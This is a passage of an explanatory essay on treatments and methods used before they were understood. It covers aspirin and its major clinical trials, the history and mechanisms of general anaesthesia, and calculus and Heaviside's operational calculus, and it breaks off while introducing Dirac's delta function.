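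Philip Majerus and colleagues used radioactive aspirin to discover the last step. Roth and Majerus (1975), in *The mechanism of the effect of aspirin on human platelets*, labelled either the acetyl group or the rest of the molecule. Platelet proteins became radioactive only when the label was on the acetyl group, so aspirin was transferring that group to them. Three proteins received it, but only one became saturated at a low concentration, as a specific target should. After volunteers took ordinary aspirin, this protein in their platelets took up no radioactive acetyl for two days and needed another twelve to recover fully. That matched the rate at which the body replaces its platelets. Roth, Stanford and Majerus (1975), in *Acetylation of prostaglandin synthase by aspirin*, then found that aspirin labelled a single protein of the same size in sheep and cattle tissue rich in the enzyme.

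Aspirin changes COX permanently, so a cell can recover only by making new COX. Most cells can do this, but platelets cannot, and they stay impaired for the rest of their lives. A small daily dose is therefore enough to keep thromboxane low.

Around 1991 researchers found that the enzyme has two forms. Most tissues contain COX-1 all the time, and it makes the prostaglandins that protect the stomach as well as the thromboxane in platelets. Cells make COX-2 mainly in response to inflammation. The active site of COX-2 is slightly larger, so arachidonic acid can still get past the acetyl group, but the enzyme then turns it into a different product.

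The acetylation explanation is still incomplete. Salicylic acid, aspirin's parent compound, has no acetyl group to transfer, and its sodium salt was the weakest of the three drugs in Vane's test-tube experiments. Yet doctors had successfully treated rheumatism with the salt for decades, so something other than acetylation must account for its effects.

### 1971 or 1995

Writers disagree about when science explained aspirin because they have different steps in mind. In the 1982 Nobel *Award ceremony speech*, Pernow credits Vane with explaining "all at once" how the drug works, which points to 1971. *Time*, reporting on the *Nature* papers, more cautiously called them a partial answer. Work in 1975 identified the reaction between aspirin and the enzyme. The 1995 date comes from Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995), *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*. They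 treated COX-1 with a close relative of aspirin, crystallized the treated enzyme, and used X-rays to locate its atoms. The structure showed that the acetyl group physically blocks the enzyme's channel rather than forcing the enzyme into a new shape.

Scientists already knew which enzyme aspirin interfered with, and the Chicago team filled in the details, as The Roanoke Times correctly reported. The Spokesman-Review's *Scientist Uncovers Aspirin Mystery*, published that year, wrongly said that scientists did not know how aspirin worked until then. The late date also appears in discussions of "intellectual debt", a name for using answers before anyone can explain them, and it overstates how long aspirin went unexplained. For a doctor, the 1971 discovery was the important step because it explained why the same action relieved a sore joint and hurt the stomach.

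### Evidence without a mechanism: ISIS-2

Stone could not tell patients he had cured from patients who would have recovered anyway. A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning patients at random to receive either the drug or a dummy pill, called a placebo. The two groups then have roughly equal numbers of older patients, sicker patients and patients who would recover anyway, and they are also roughly balanced on differences nobody has thought of. If the groups fare differently by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause, and researchers can conclude this without knowing how it works.

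ISIS-2, the Second International Study of Infarct Survival, published in *The Lancet* in 1988, established aspirin as an emergency treatment for heart attacks. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle. Doctors at 417 hospitals enrolled 17,187 people within 24 hours of the first symptoms of a suspected attack. The trial tested 160 milligrams of aspirin a day for a month and a one-hour infusion of streptokinase, which dissolves clots. Patients were randomly assigned to aspirin, streptokinase, both or neither, with placebos in place of any drug they did not get. This design let the organisers use every patient to assess both drugs.

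After five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4 per cent) had died of heart or blood vessel disease, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on placebo tablets (11.8 per cent). The difference is about 24 lives for every thousand people treated. If aspirin did nothing, luck would typically make groups of this size differ by around half a percentage point. The actual gap was about five times as large, which luck alone would produce in fewer than one trial in a million. Of the patients who received both drugs, 8.0 per cent died, compared with 13.2 per cent of those who received neither.

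Doctors could have acted on these figures even if they had never heard of thromboxane. But research on platelets had given the organisers their reason to test a headache pill on heart attacks.

### What people found out late

Nearly ninety years passed between aspirin's first sale and ISIS-2. Researchers first described its effect on platelets in the late 1960s, and *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts that they considered it a minor defect in clotting. The tests of the time made the effect look weak. It looked important only after biochemists identified thromboxane and saw how completely aspirin shut down its production. Antiplatelet drugs, of which aspirin is the best known, reduce non-fatal heart attacks and strokes by 25 to 30 per cent in people who already have cardiovascular disease, according to *Aspirin: Pharmacology and Clinical Applications*.

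Ignorance of the mechanism explains only part of the delay. In principle, someone could have run a trial without knowing how aspirin worked, but randomized drug trials became common only after the 1940s, and large ones are expensive. Without a known mechanism, there was little reason to spend the money on aspirin rather than on one of many other drugs.

Reye's syndrome, a harm of aspirin that people found late, is a rare illness that causes brain swelling and liver damage, usually in children who seem to be recovering from flu or chickenpox. The Australian pathologist Douglas Reye described it in 1963, when parents had been giving children aspirin for fevers for over sixty years. Around 1980, American studies compared children who had the syndrome with similar children who didn't, and found that far more of those with the syndrome had taken aspirin. The US Surgeon General issued a warning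 in 1982, and warning labels followed in 1986. Ermias Belay and colleagues wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999 that reported US cases had fallen from 555 in 1980 to no more than 36 a year after 1987.

This is poor evidence that knowing the mechanism would have saved the children. Vane had published his discovery about ten years before the warnings, and nothing in it pointed to the danger. A trial probably wouldn't have revealed it either, because so few children who took aspirin fell ill. Doctors found the link by collecting cases, and they are still uncertain how aspirin contributes to the syndrome.

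### Drugs that did what their designers intended

Knowing the mechanism can also make people too confident. In the 1980s, many doctors gave drugs such as encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats. They had a good argument. Survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, sudden deaths usually come from a disordered heartbeat, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats.

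The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. The main comparison included only patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed in an initial test, which made the trial favourable to the drugs. Debra Echt and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991 that the drugs had more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the extra beats as intended. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

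The usual explanation is that the drugs slow electrical signals in the heart, which in damaged muscle can set off the fatal rhythms the drugs were meant to prevent. Doctors knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats and assumed that this would prevent those rhythms, but the extra beats were a sign of the danger, and suppressing them did not remove it. CAST is one of the best-known cases of doctors abandoning a medical practice after it was tested.

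Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, came directly from the discovery of COX-2. If COX-1 protected the stomach and COX-2 drove inflammation, a drug that blocked only COX-2 should relieve arthritis without causing ulcers. UChicago Medicine's *How aspirin works* (1995) quoted Michael Garavito, who led the crystal work, as saying that four years earlier the industry had agreed "you couldn't build a better aspirin". A side pocket in COX-2 now made it possible, because chemists could design a molecule that fit COX-2 but not COX-1.

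The prediction about the stomach was right. Claire Bombardier and colleagues (2000) compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older drug that blocks both enzymes, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on rofecoxib had about half as many serious stomach and upper gut problems, but 0.4 per cent of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart, as aspirin does. Robert Bresalier and colleagues (2005) ruled that explanation out by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo, in a trial of 2,586 people that tested whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. In the rofecoxib group 46 people had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

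Wood describes the mechanism that most researchers now accept. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clotting, while blood vessel walls seem to use COX-2 to make prostacyclin, which inhibits it. A drug that blocks only COX-2 therefore suppresses prostacyclin but not thromboxane. In 1999, the year rofecoxib went on sale, Brendan McAdam and colleagues reported this effect from a similar drug in healthy volunteers and raised the possibility of heart risk. The mechanism gave researchers a reason to make rofecoxib and a reason to worry about it, but they couldn't use it to predict how many heart attacks the drug would cause.

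### Daily aspirin for healthy people

If aspirin saves people who are having heart attacks, it seems reasonable for healthy people to take it to prevent one. Vane thought so, and he and Botting opened their 2003 review by claiming that a daily aspirin "doubles the chances of a long life".

Aspirin prevents harmful clots by reducing thromboxane, but the same reduction makes people bleed more easily. Knowing this mechanism isn't enough to decide who should take aspirin, because the balance of benefit and harm depends on the patient. During a heart attack, the risk of dying from a clot is so high that the benefit easily outweighs the risk of bleeding. A healthy person has a much lower risk of clots, so aspirin helps less, and the risk of bleeding increases with age.

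ASPREE, short for Aspirin in Reducing Events in the Elderly, measured the balance. John McNeil and colleagues enrolled 19,114 people in Australia and the United States who had no known heart disease, dementia or serious disability. Most were 70 or over. Half took 100 milligrams of aspirin a day and half took placebo, for a median of 4.7 years. The results, which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, were as follows:

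| Outcome, per 1,000 people per year | Aspirin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Death, dementia or lasting disability | 21.5 | 21.2 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Major bleeding | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Death from any cause | 12.7 | 11.1 |

Chance could easily explain the small difference in cardiovascular disease, but not the extra bleeding. More people died on aspirin, mostly because more died of cancer. The extra deaths were unexpected, and earlier studies had suggested the opposite, so McNeil and colleagues advised caution. At the very least, the trial does not support the idea that aspirin prolongs life in healthy older people.

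In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises American doctors, recommended that people aged 60 or over not start taking daily aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Its advice does not cover people who have already had one, for whom the evidence for aspirin is much better.

### What trials and mechanisms are each good for

A trial's results are most reliable for people like its participants, taking the same dose. ISIS-2 supports taking aspirin for a month after a heart attack, but it provides little evidence about healthy people taking it for twenty years. Both trials used low doses of aspirin, but neither could have replaced the other.

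Mechanisms are more useful for working out what to test or watch for next. Platelet biochemistry led researchers to try aspirin, a headache drug, against heart attacks. Knowing a mechanism can also help predict interactions between drugs. Loll and colleagues found salicylic acid in their crystals at a position where it could block aspirin, which fitted earlier evidence that it weakens aspirin's effect. Ibuprofen taken shortly before aspirin can also block it, by occupying the channel until the aspirin has left the blood. That interaction would be hard to find by testing random pairs of drugs.

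Knowing how a drug works also helps researchers interpret results for subgroups of patients, which can mislead. To illustrate this, the ISIS-2 investigators divided their patients by star sign and found that aspirin seemed slightly harmful to those born under Gemini or Libra. With enough subgroups, a drug will appear to fail in some by chance, and a known mechanism helps researchers decide which differences to take seriously. For example, people who replace their platelets unusually fast might regain their ability to clot before the next day's tablet. That is a good reason to try giving them aspirin twice a day, but only a trial could show whether this would prevent more heart attacks than it caused serious bleeds.

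## General anaesthesia: a dosing rule without a mechanism

Doctors have used general anaesthetics, the drugs that make patients unconscious for surgery, since the 1840s. Scientists still disagree about how these drugs work, whereas pharmacologists explained aspirin's main action after about seventy years. Anaesthetists have nevertheless learned to give anaesthetics with very few deaths, largely because they can watch each patient and adjust the dose as needed.

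### Ether and chloroform

On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a Boston dentist, gave ether vapour to a patient at the Massachusetts General Hospital while a surgeon cut into the flesh near the patient's jaw. The Massachusetts Historical Society's *Object of the Month* notes that Crawford Long had already operated with ether in Georgia, but without publicity. Morton's ether only partly worked. Bigelow's *Insensibility During Surgical Operations Produced by Inhalation* (1846), an account by one of the hospital's surgeons, reports that the patient muttered during the operation and said afterwards that it felt as though his skin had been scratched with a hoe. The next day a surgeon removed a tumour from the arm of a woman who had been given ether, and she said she had known nothing of it.

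Morton's patients breathed air through a glass globe that held ether-soaked sponges. Most became insensible within two to eight minutes and woke two to five minutes later. Doctors could control how long a patient inhaled the vapour, but had little control over its strength. They watched the pulse, the pupils and the breathing, though Bigelow found no consistent pattern in the pulse or pupils. Watching the pulse still helped in at least one case, when Bigelow felt a young man's pulse weaken after about twenty-five minutes of inhaling and suggested stopping. The man's doctors put cold water on his head, gave him ammonia and made him walk for half an hour before he could lift his head.

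Chloroform was stronger than ether and more pleasant to use. James Simpson introduced it in Edinburgh in late 1847, and it soon replaced ether across most of Europe. On 28 January 1848, Hannah Greener, a fifteen-year-old who lived near Newcastle, inhaled about a teaspoonful from a cloth before an operation to remove a toenail. She seemed unconscious after half a minute. She kicked when the surgeon began to cut, her lips turned white, and she died within two minutes.

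Simpson blamed the brandy she was given as she was dying. John Snow, a London doctor who specialised in anaesthesia, blamed the strength of the vapour. In *On the fatal cases of inhalation of chloroform* (1849), he estimated that she had breathed air containing 10 or 15 per cent chloroform, when it should have contained about 5. In his tests on animals, 5 per cent or less stopped the breathing first, and the heart beat on for a minute or two, so he could revive them by artificial respiration. At 10 per cent or more, the heart stopped at about the same time as the breathing, and he could not revive them. He also put the same amount of chloroform in two jars, one six times as large as the other, with a linnet in each. The linnet in the small jar died in half a minute, while the one in the large jar fell asleep and recovered.

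Snow calculated that a surgeon who removed the chloroform cloth as soon as the patient went limp might already have given enough to stop the breathing. He measured chloroform in minims, drops of about 0.06 millilitres, and estimated that an adult needed 18 in the blood for surgery. About 30 would stop the breathing and 36 the heart. A patient breathing strong vapour could have another 12 in the lungs, which would bring the total in the blood to 30 once absorbed.

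He responded with an inhaler that used cold water to limit evaporation and a valve to let in more air. Simpson had recommended a handkerchief and saw it as an advantage that chloroform needed no apparatus.

Snow was too confident in calling chloroform "perfectly safe when carefully regulated". Lee's *Pharmacology- Inhalant Anesthetics*, a set of teaching notes, lists a danger Snow did not know about. Chloroform makes the heart liable to fatal rhythms when adrenaline is in the blood, and frightened patients release adrenaline. This may have happened in one of Snow's own cases. A seventeen-year-old boy in Lyons inhaled slowly for about five minutes with a normal pulse, then suddenly struggled, and his pulse stopped while he was still breathing. Snow supposed that the boy had taken an unusually deep breath.

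Doctors could compare the two drugs without settling such questions if they knew how many people had inhaled each. Andrews gathered 209,893 cases in *The Relative Dangers of Anæsthesia by Chloroform and Ether* (1870), although two French authors had declared that nobody would ever know these numbers. By 1929, Stock's *Anæsthetics* put the immediate death rate at one in 2,000 to 3,000 for chloroform and one in 16,000 for ether.

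### Minimum alveolar concentration

Snow's percentages described the air a patient breathed in, but the drug's effect depends on how much of it reaches the brain, which is hard to measure during an operation. In 1963 Giles Merkel and Edmond Eger found a practical substitute by measuring the drug in the alveoli, the tiny air sacs of the lungs (Vital Times, 2017). After some minutes of steady breathing, the pressure of the drug there is about the same as in the blood and the brain, and an anaesthetist can estimate it from the last part of each breath out.

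The minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, is the concentration of an inhaled anaesthetic in the alveoli that keeps half of subjects from moving in response to a painful stimulus, such as a surgeon's first cut. A lower MAC means a stronger drug. Isoflurane has a MAC of about 1.15 per cent, and Lee advises 1.2 to 1.5 times the MAC for surgery, because half of patients would still move at the MAC itself. MAC falls with age, low body temperature, pregnancy and other sedatives, but varies little between healthy adults. Half a MAC of one gas and half a MAC of another together have roughly the same effect as one MAC of either.

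MAC is based on whether a patient moves, which is easy to see, and anaesthetists can use it without a theory of why the patient stops moving.

### The Meyer–Overton rule

Around 1900 Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton, working separately, found that substances that dissolve better in oil are stronger anaesthetics. To put numbers on this, chemists let a gas settle between olive oil and air and divide its concentration in the oil by its concentration in the air. The result is the oil/gas partition coefficient, written here as λ. The modern form of the rule is

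MAC × λ ≈ constant

with MAC as a pressure in atmospheres, so that 1 per cent is 0.01. The figures below are Lee's, except for xenon. Its MAC of 71 per cent comes from *The environmental effects of anesthetic agents and anesthesia practices*, and its λ of 1.9 is a commonly quoted value assumed here.

| Anaesthetic | MAC (atmospheres) | λ (oil/gas) | MAC × λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrous oxide | 1.05 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
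| Xenon | 0.71 | 1.9 | 1.35 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0115 | 97 | 1.12 |
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 220 | 1.65 |
| Methoxyflurane | 0.002 | 950 | 1.90 |
| Chloroform | 0.0077 | 400 | 3.08 |

Methoxyflurane is about 500 times as strong as nitrous oxide, yet their products of MAC and solubility differ by less than a third. Of the eleven anaesthetics Lee lists, all except chloroform have products between 1.06 and 1.90. *The anesthetic potencies of alkanethiols for rats* (Zhang, Trudell and colleagues, 2000) gives an average of 1.82 for conventional inhaled anaesthetics, with a standard deviation of 0.56. A chemist who had made halothane and measured only its solubility of 220 could have predicted a MAC of 1.82 ÷ 220, or 0.83 per cent. The measured value is 0.75 per cent.

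These drugs have almost nothing else in common. Xenon is a single atom that hardly reacts with anything, and halothane is a small carbon molecule that contains fluorine, chlorine and bromine.

### Why the rule pointed to the wrong place

MAC is the amount of drug in the gas, and multiplying it by λ gives the amount that would dissolve in oil in contact with that gas. So the rule amounts to a claim that patients stop moving when the drug reaches a certain concentration in some oily part of the body, and that this concentration is the same for every drug.

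The obvious oily part of a nerve cell is its outer membrane, a thin double layer of fat molecules. For most of the twentieth century, scientists thought that anaesthetics dissolved in this membrane and disturbed it, perhaps by swelling it or making it more fluid, until the cell could no longer signal properly. The theory explained why such different molecules had the same effect.

But the rule only shows that the drugs act somewhere that resembles olive oil. Proteins often have oily pockets too, and *Centennial for the Meyer-Overton rule* (Ueda and Matsuki, 2000) points out that the correlation cannot show whether the drugs act in those pockets or in the membrane. The drugs' effect on membranes also seemed too small to explain anaesthesia. *Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action and Neurotoxicity* cites work showing that warming a membrane by 1°C changes it about as much as an anaesthetic does,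 and a slight fever does not make people unconscious.

Nicholas Franks and William Lieb tested the alternative, that anaesthetics act directly on proteins, in *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?* (1984). They used luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, because they could purify it and study it in water with no membrane present. For each drug, they measured the concentration that halved the enzyme's activity. This concentration was essentially the same as the one that anaesthetizes animals, across drugs whose potency varied 100,000-fold. The drugs inhibited the enzyme by competing with luciferin, the molecule it normally acts on, for a binding site that could hold one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

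The experiment showed that a protein with no fat around it can reproduce the whole correlation, so decades of evidence for the membrane theory fit its main rival equally well. Luciferase itself cannot be the target in the brain, because people do not have it.

### Where the rule fails

Three kinds of exception gave researchers better clues than the rule itself.

Some molecules dissolve well in oil but don't anaesthetize. *The Molecular Mechanisms of Anesthetic Action* describes compounds, found by Donald Koblin and Eger, that should be reasonably strong anaesthetics, judging by their solubility. Some, called transitional compounds, are weaker than predicted. Others, called non-immobilizers, don't stop animals from moving, whatever the dose. If dissolving in the membrane were enough to cause anaesthesia, the non-immobilizers should work.

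In a family of chain-shaped molecules such as the alcohols, each extra carbon atom makes the molecule more soluble in oil and more potent, up to a point. Alcohols with more than about a dozen carbons don't work as anaesthetics, although their solubility in oil keeps rising. A pocket of fixed size would explain this cutoff, because longer chains wouldn't fit. The rule is less accurate even for chains short enough to work. Doubling the oil solubility of a conventional anaesthetic roughly halves the dose needed, but *Effect of n-Alkane Kinetics in Rats on Potency Estimations* (1994) implies that for simple hydrocarbon chains it cuts the dose by only about 40 per cent.

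Isoflurane comes in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Both dissolve equally well in oil, but a protein pocket can fit one better than the other. *General Anesthetics* (Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová, 2025) reviews experiments on snail nerve cells in which one form was about twice as effective as the other on the most sensitive ion channels, the proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane. The difference is smaller in whole animals, according to *Inhaled Anesthetics*, which weakens the evidence that isoflurane works by acting on proteins.

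By 1994 most researchers no longer accepted the membrane theory. *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia* (Franks and Lieb, 1994) declared it "now clear" that anaesthetics act directly on proteins. Anaesthetists kept using MAC, since they had never needed the theory to set a dose.

### The etomidate mice

The best evidence that an anaesthetic acts through a particular protein concerns etomidate, an injected anaesthetic. In a test tube, it increases the activity of the GABA-A receptor, an ion channel that opens when the chemical signal GABA binds to it. The open channel lets chloride into the nerve cell, which makes the cell less likely to fire. But a drug can affect many proteins in a test tube, and only some of them contribute to its effect in an animal.

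Researchers dealt with this by breeding knock-in mice, in which they replace a gene with a slightly altered version. The receptor is made of five subunits. In 2003, Rachel Jurd and colleagues reported in the *FASEB Journal* that they had changed a single amino acid in one kind of subunit, called beta-3. The change made the receptor insensitive to etomidate but still able to respond to GABA. Etomidate no longer stopped these mice from pulling back a pinched paw, and it knocked them out for less time. The same was true of propofol, the most common injected anaesthetic. Halothane still worked, though somewhat less well.

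David Reynolds and colleagues changed a different subunit, beta-2, in the same year. Etomidate still anaesthetised their mice, but low doses sedated them much less than usual. So etomidate sedates largely through one form of the receptor and produces deep anaesthesia largely through another. These experiments come close to proving where etomidate acts, and they show that the finding does not apply to halothane.

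### Targets, circuits and consciousness in 2025 and 2026

Reviewers now broadly agree that different anaesthetics have different molecular targets. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* sorts the drugs into three groups. Etomidate and propofol act mainly on GABA-A receptors. Nitrous oxide, xenon and ketamine mainly block the NMDA receptor, which normally excites nerve cells. Vapours such as isoflurane affect GABA-A receptors, glycine receptors, potassium channels and other targets, and it is hard to say which of these effects produce anaesthesia. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, from November 2025, says it is unclear which targets matter most for clinical anaesthesia, and Čižmáriková and colleagues find no final agreement on the mechanism. They also describe a recent proposal that partly revives the role of fat, in which anaesthetics disturb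 a fatty site in the membrane and so switch on a potassium channel.

Knowing an anaesthetic's target on a single cell doesn't explain its effect on the whole brain. Reviewers agree that most anaesthetics disrupt communication between brain regions without silencing them. *Bridging neural circuits and clinical outcomes* (March 2026) describes weaker links between the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the thalamus, a hub deep inside it that relays signals from the senses. *Windows to Consciousness* concentrates on links between the front of the cortex and the areas behind it. Researchers have not settled which of these changes causes unconsciousness and which merely accompany it. Going under and waking up also seem to be separate processes, according to *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction*. Ketamine is hard to fit into any single account because much of the brain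 stays active under it.

Consciousness is the hardest level because researchers can't observe it directly. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, warns that a patient who doesn't respond and later remembers nothing may still have had experiences. Bigelow met the same difficulty in 1846. One of his patients cried out when the surgeon cut a nerve in her leg, and an Irishman complained of pain because he had been promised there would be none, but neither remembered it afterwards.

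Anaesthetists can test for awareness under anaesthesia with a tourniquet that keeps muscle-paralysing drugs out of one forearm, so a patient who is aware can squeeze a hand when asked. Robert Sanders and colleagues reported in *Anesthesiology* in 2017 that 12 of 260 patients squeezed a hand on request shortly after a doctor placed a breathing tube. None of them remembered it. The two best-known theories of consciousness both predict that breaking up communication across the brain should abolish consciousness, so the findings on circuits do little to help researchers choose between them.

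### Why fewer patients die

In 1954 Henry Beecher and Donald Todd published a survey of 599,548 anaesthetics given at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952. They judged that anaesthesia had caused or substantially contributed to 384 deaths, or 6.4 per 10,000. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports that most recent surveys put deaths from anaesthesia below 1 per 10,000, and that this is two to three times better than in the 1980s.

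Death rates have certainly fallen, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Surveys differ in how they attribute deaths to the anaesthetic, the operation or the disease, and some leave out heart surgery or younger patients. Counting every death avoids this judgement but includes deaths from other causes, and the result depends on when the counting stops. *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery* pooled studies from 41 countries. Deaths around the time of the operation fell from 227 per 10,000 before 2000 to 46 afterwards. Deaths within thirty days fell from 346 to 292, a difference that chance could explain.

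Patients have changed too. *Associations between ASA Physical Status and postoperative mortality at 48 h* compared over 700,000 recent anaesthetics with a historical group, grouping patients by how ill they were beforehand. Emergency patients did better than before in every class except those already close to death. In that class, 19.7 per cent died within two days, compared with 9.5 per cent in the older group. Surgeons may now operate on people they would once have considered past saving.

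Anaesthetists usually credit the improvement to monitoring, training and better equipment. Two monitors became standard in rich countries in the 1980s and 1990s. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows within a few breaths whether a tube has gone into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Both depend on a good understanding of breathing and blood, but not on any theory of unconsciousness. They are useful because an anaesthetist who sees the oxygen falling usually has time to correct it.

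Nobody has measured how much monitoring reduced deaths from anaesthesia. The largest attempt was a randomized trial in Denmark, which Jakob Moller and colleagues published in *Anesthesiology* in 1993. They assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have a pulse oximeter or not. Anaesthetists noticed low oxygen in 7.9 per cent of patients with the device and 0.4 per cent of those without, but about the same number died in each group. At 1980s death rates, a trial of that size would include only a handful of deaths from anaesthesia, far too few to show whether the device prevented any.

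Knowledge of how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness can't have contributed much to the fall in anaesthetic deaths. By the 1980s the death rate was already less than half what Beecher and Todd had reported, if the surveys are at all comparable, and Jurd and Reynolds did not publish their mouse experiments on how anaesthetics work until 2003.

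## Mathematical methods used before they were justified

Mathematicians have also relied on methods they could not explain, but they lacked a justification rather than a mechanism. A calculation works without justification when its answers prove correct when checked, even though some of its steps are undefined or contradict one another. For example, crossing out the 6s in 16/64 correctly leaves 1/4. The same trick works for 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98, so a pupil could test it on four fractions and get the right answer each time. But for 13/35 it gives 1/5, which is wrong.

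### Infinitesimals and Berkeley's objection

In the late seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz separately developed calculus, the mathematics of slopes and rates of change. To find the slope of the curve y = x² in Newton's manner, let x grow by a tiny amount o. The square then grows by

(x + o)² − x² = 2xo + o²

Dividing by o gives 2x + o. Since o is infinitely small (an infinitesimal), drop it, and the slope is 2x.

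George Berkeley, an Irish philosopher and clergyman, attacked this reasoning in *The Analyst* in 1734. He pointed out that the calculation divides by o, which is legitimate only if o is not zero, but then drops o in the last step as though it were zero. If o had been zero from the start, there would have been no increments to compare. He argued that nobody may assume one thing, derive a result from it, then assume the opposite and keep the result.

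Berkeley was defending religion, and he thought that people who accepted such reasoning had no right to reject Christianity for its mysteries. He did not dispute the answers, but he objected to mathematicians using correct answers as proof that the method was sound. He warned that their pupils might "confound the usefulness of a Rule with the certainty of a Truth".

Berkeley also tried to explain why calculus gave correct answers, by showing that two errors cancelled. The tangent to y = x² at a point can be drawn by finding where it crosses the horizontal axis. A line through that point and a second point on the curve, a horizontal distance v further along, crosses the axis at a distance of x²/(2x + v) from the spot directly below the first point. Dropping v gives the correct distance for the tangent, x/2. At x = 1 with v = 0.1, the line through two points gives 0.476 and the tangent gives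 0.5. Berkeley said that the first error was to treat the line through two points as the tangent, which made the distance too short, and that the second error, dropping v, lengthened it by exactly the same amount. *Is mathematical history written by the victors?* (2013) calls this explanation circular. In another example, Berkeley proved that the errors cancelled by using a theorem of the ancient Greek geometer Apollonius that already gave the tangent.

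The same work argues that Berkeley misunderstood Leibniz, who did not set the increment to zero. Leibniz treated two quantities as equal when they differed by something infinitely small, so he was not contradicting himself. But he could not prove that a consistent number system contains such quantities.

Mathematicians eventually repaired the method in two ways. In the nineteenth century, Augustin-Louis Cauchy and later Karl Weierstrass replaced infinitesimals with limits. On this definition, a function f has slope d at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that

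|(f(x + h) − f(x))/h − d| < ε whenever 0 < |h| < δ

For x², the difference quotient is 2x + h, which differs from 2x by h, so δ = ε works for every ε > 0. The increment h is never zero, and the proof doesn't require dropping it.

In the 1960s the logician Abraham Robinson brought infinitesimals back. His non-standard analysis uses a larger number system that includes infinitely small numbers and obeys the same algebra as the ordinary one. Every finite number in it is infinitely close to exactly one ordinary number, called its standard part. The slope of x² is the standard part of 2x + o, where o is infinitely small but not zero. Taking the standard part is a kind of rounding that gives 2x without setting o to zero. Nearly three centuries after Leibniz published his procedure, Robinson showed that it was sound with little change.

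### Heaviside's operators

Oliver Heaviside (1850–1925) was a self-taught English telegraph engineer. He studied how signals travel along undersea cables, and *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem* (2024) connects his symbolic methods to this work on currents that change suddenly. Suppose someone connects a battery of voltage E to a coil at time t = 0. The coil has resistance R and inductance L, which makes it oppose changes in the current. The current i obeys the equation

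L di/dt + Ri = E

Heaviside's method solves it like this:

1. Write p for the instruction d/dt, "differentiate with respect to time". The equation becomes (R + Lp)i = E.
2. Treat p as a number and divide: i = E/(R + Lp).
3. Expand the fraction in powers of 1/p: i = (E/R)[(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …].
4. Since p means "differentiate", take 1/p to mean "integrate from time 0". Integrating the constant 1 once gives t, twice gives t²/2, and three times gives t³/6.
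5. The current is then (E/R)[Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2 + (Rt/L)³/6 − …]. The bracket is the standard series for 1 − e^(−Rt/L).

So i = (E/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L)). The current rises from zero towards E/R, and reaches 63 per cent of that value at time L/R. Anyone can check this solution by substituting it into the original equation or by measuring the current.

Dividing by p has no obvious meaning, because p is an instruction. The method can also go wrong. Expanding the same fraction in powers of p instead of 1/p gives i = E/R immediately, because the derivative of a constant is zero, but this is only the final steady current, without the build-up. Ordinary algebra gives no reason to prefer either expansion, so the user had to know from experience which to choose. According to *New Symbolic Procedures in the Study of Dynamical Systems* (2026), Heaviside "did not insist on a formal justification".

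Lomadze (2016), in *An elementary purely algebraic approach to generalized functions and operational calculus*, describes two later justifications. The first uses the Laplace transform, which turns a function of time f(t) into a function of an ordinary number s:

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−st) f(t) dt

The Laplace transform of df/dt is sF(s) − f(0). If the current f starts at zero, the last term vanishes, and differentiating becomes multiplying by s. Heaviside could therefore treat p, his symbol for d/dt, as a number for a circuit that starts from rest. The f(0) term is the correction needed for a circuit that does not start from rest.

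The Polish mathematician Jan Mikusiński found the second justification in the mid-twentieth century. *Difference-differential fields of continuous functions* (2025) sets out his construction, which uses a special way of multiplying functions called convolution:

(fg)(t) = ∫₀ᵗ f(t − τ) g(τ) dτ

Multiplying a function by the constant function 1 in this way integrates it. Edward Titchmarsh proved that the product of two functions is zero only if one of them is zero. The same property lets us build fractions from whole numbers, so Mikusiński could build fractions from functions, and p is the fraction that undoes integration. *A Formalization of the Laplace Transform and Its Inversion in Lean 4* (Goldberg and Vinciguerra, 2026) presents the theory of the first justification in a form that a computer can check line by line.

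### The delta function

In the late 1920s the physicist Paul Dirac made wide use of a "function" δ(x) that is zero everywhere except at x = 0 but encloses an area of 1. No function can do this, because a single point has no width and so contributes no area. Physicists used it anyway, mainly through the rule

∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0)

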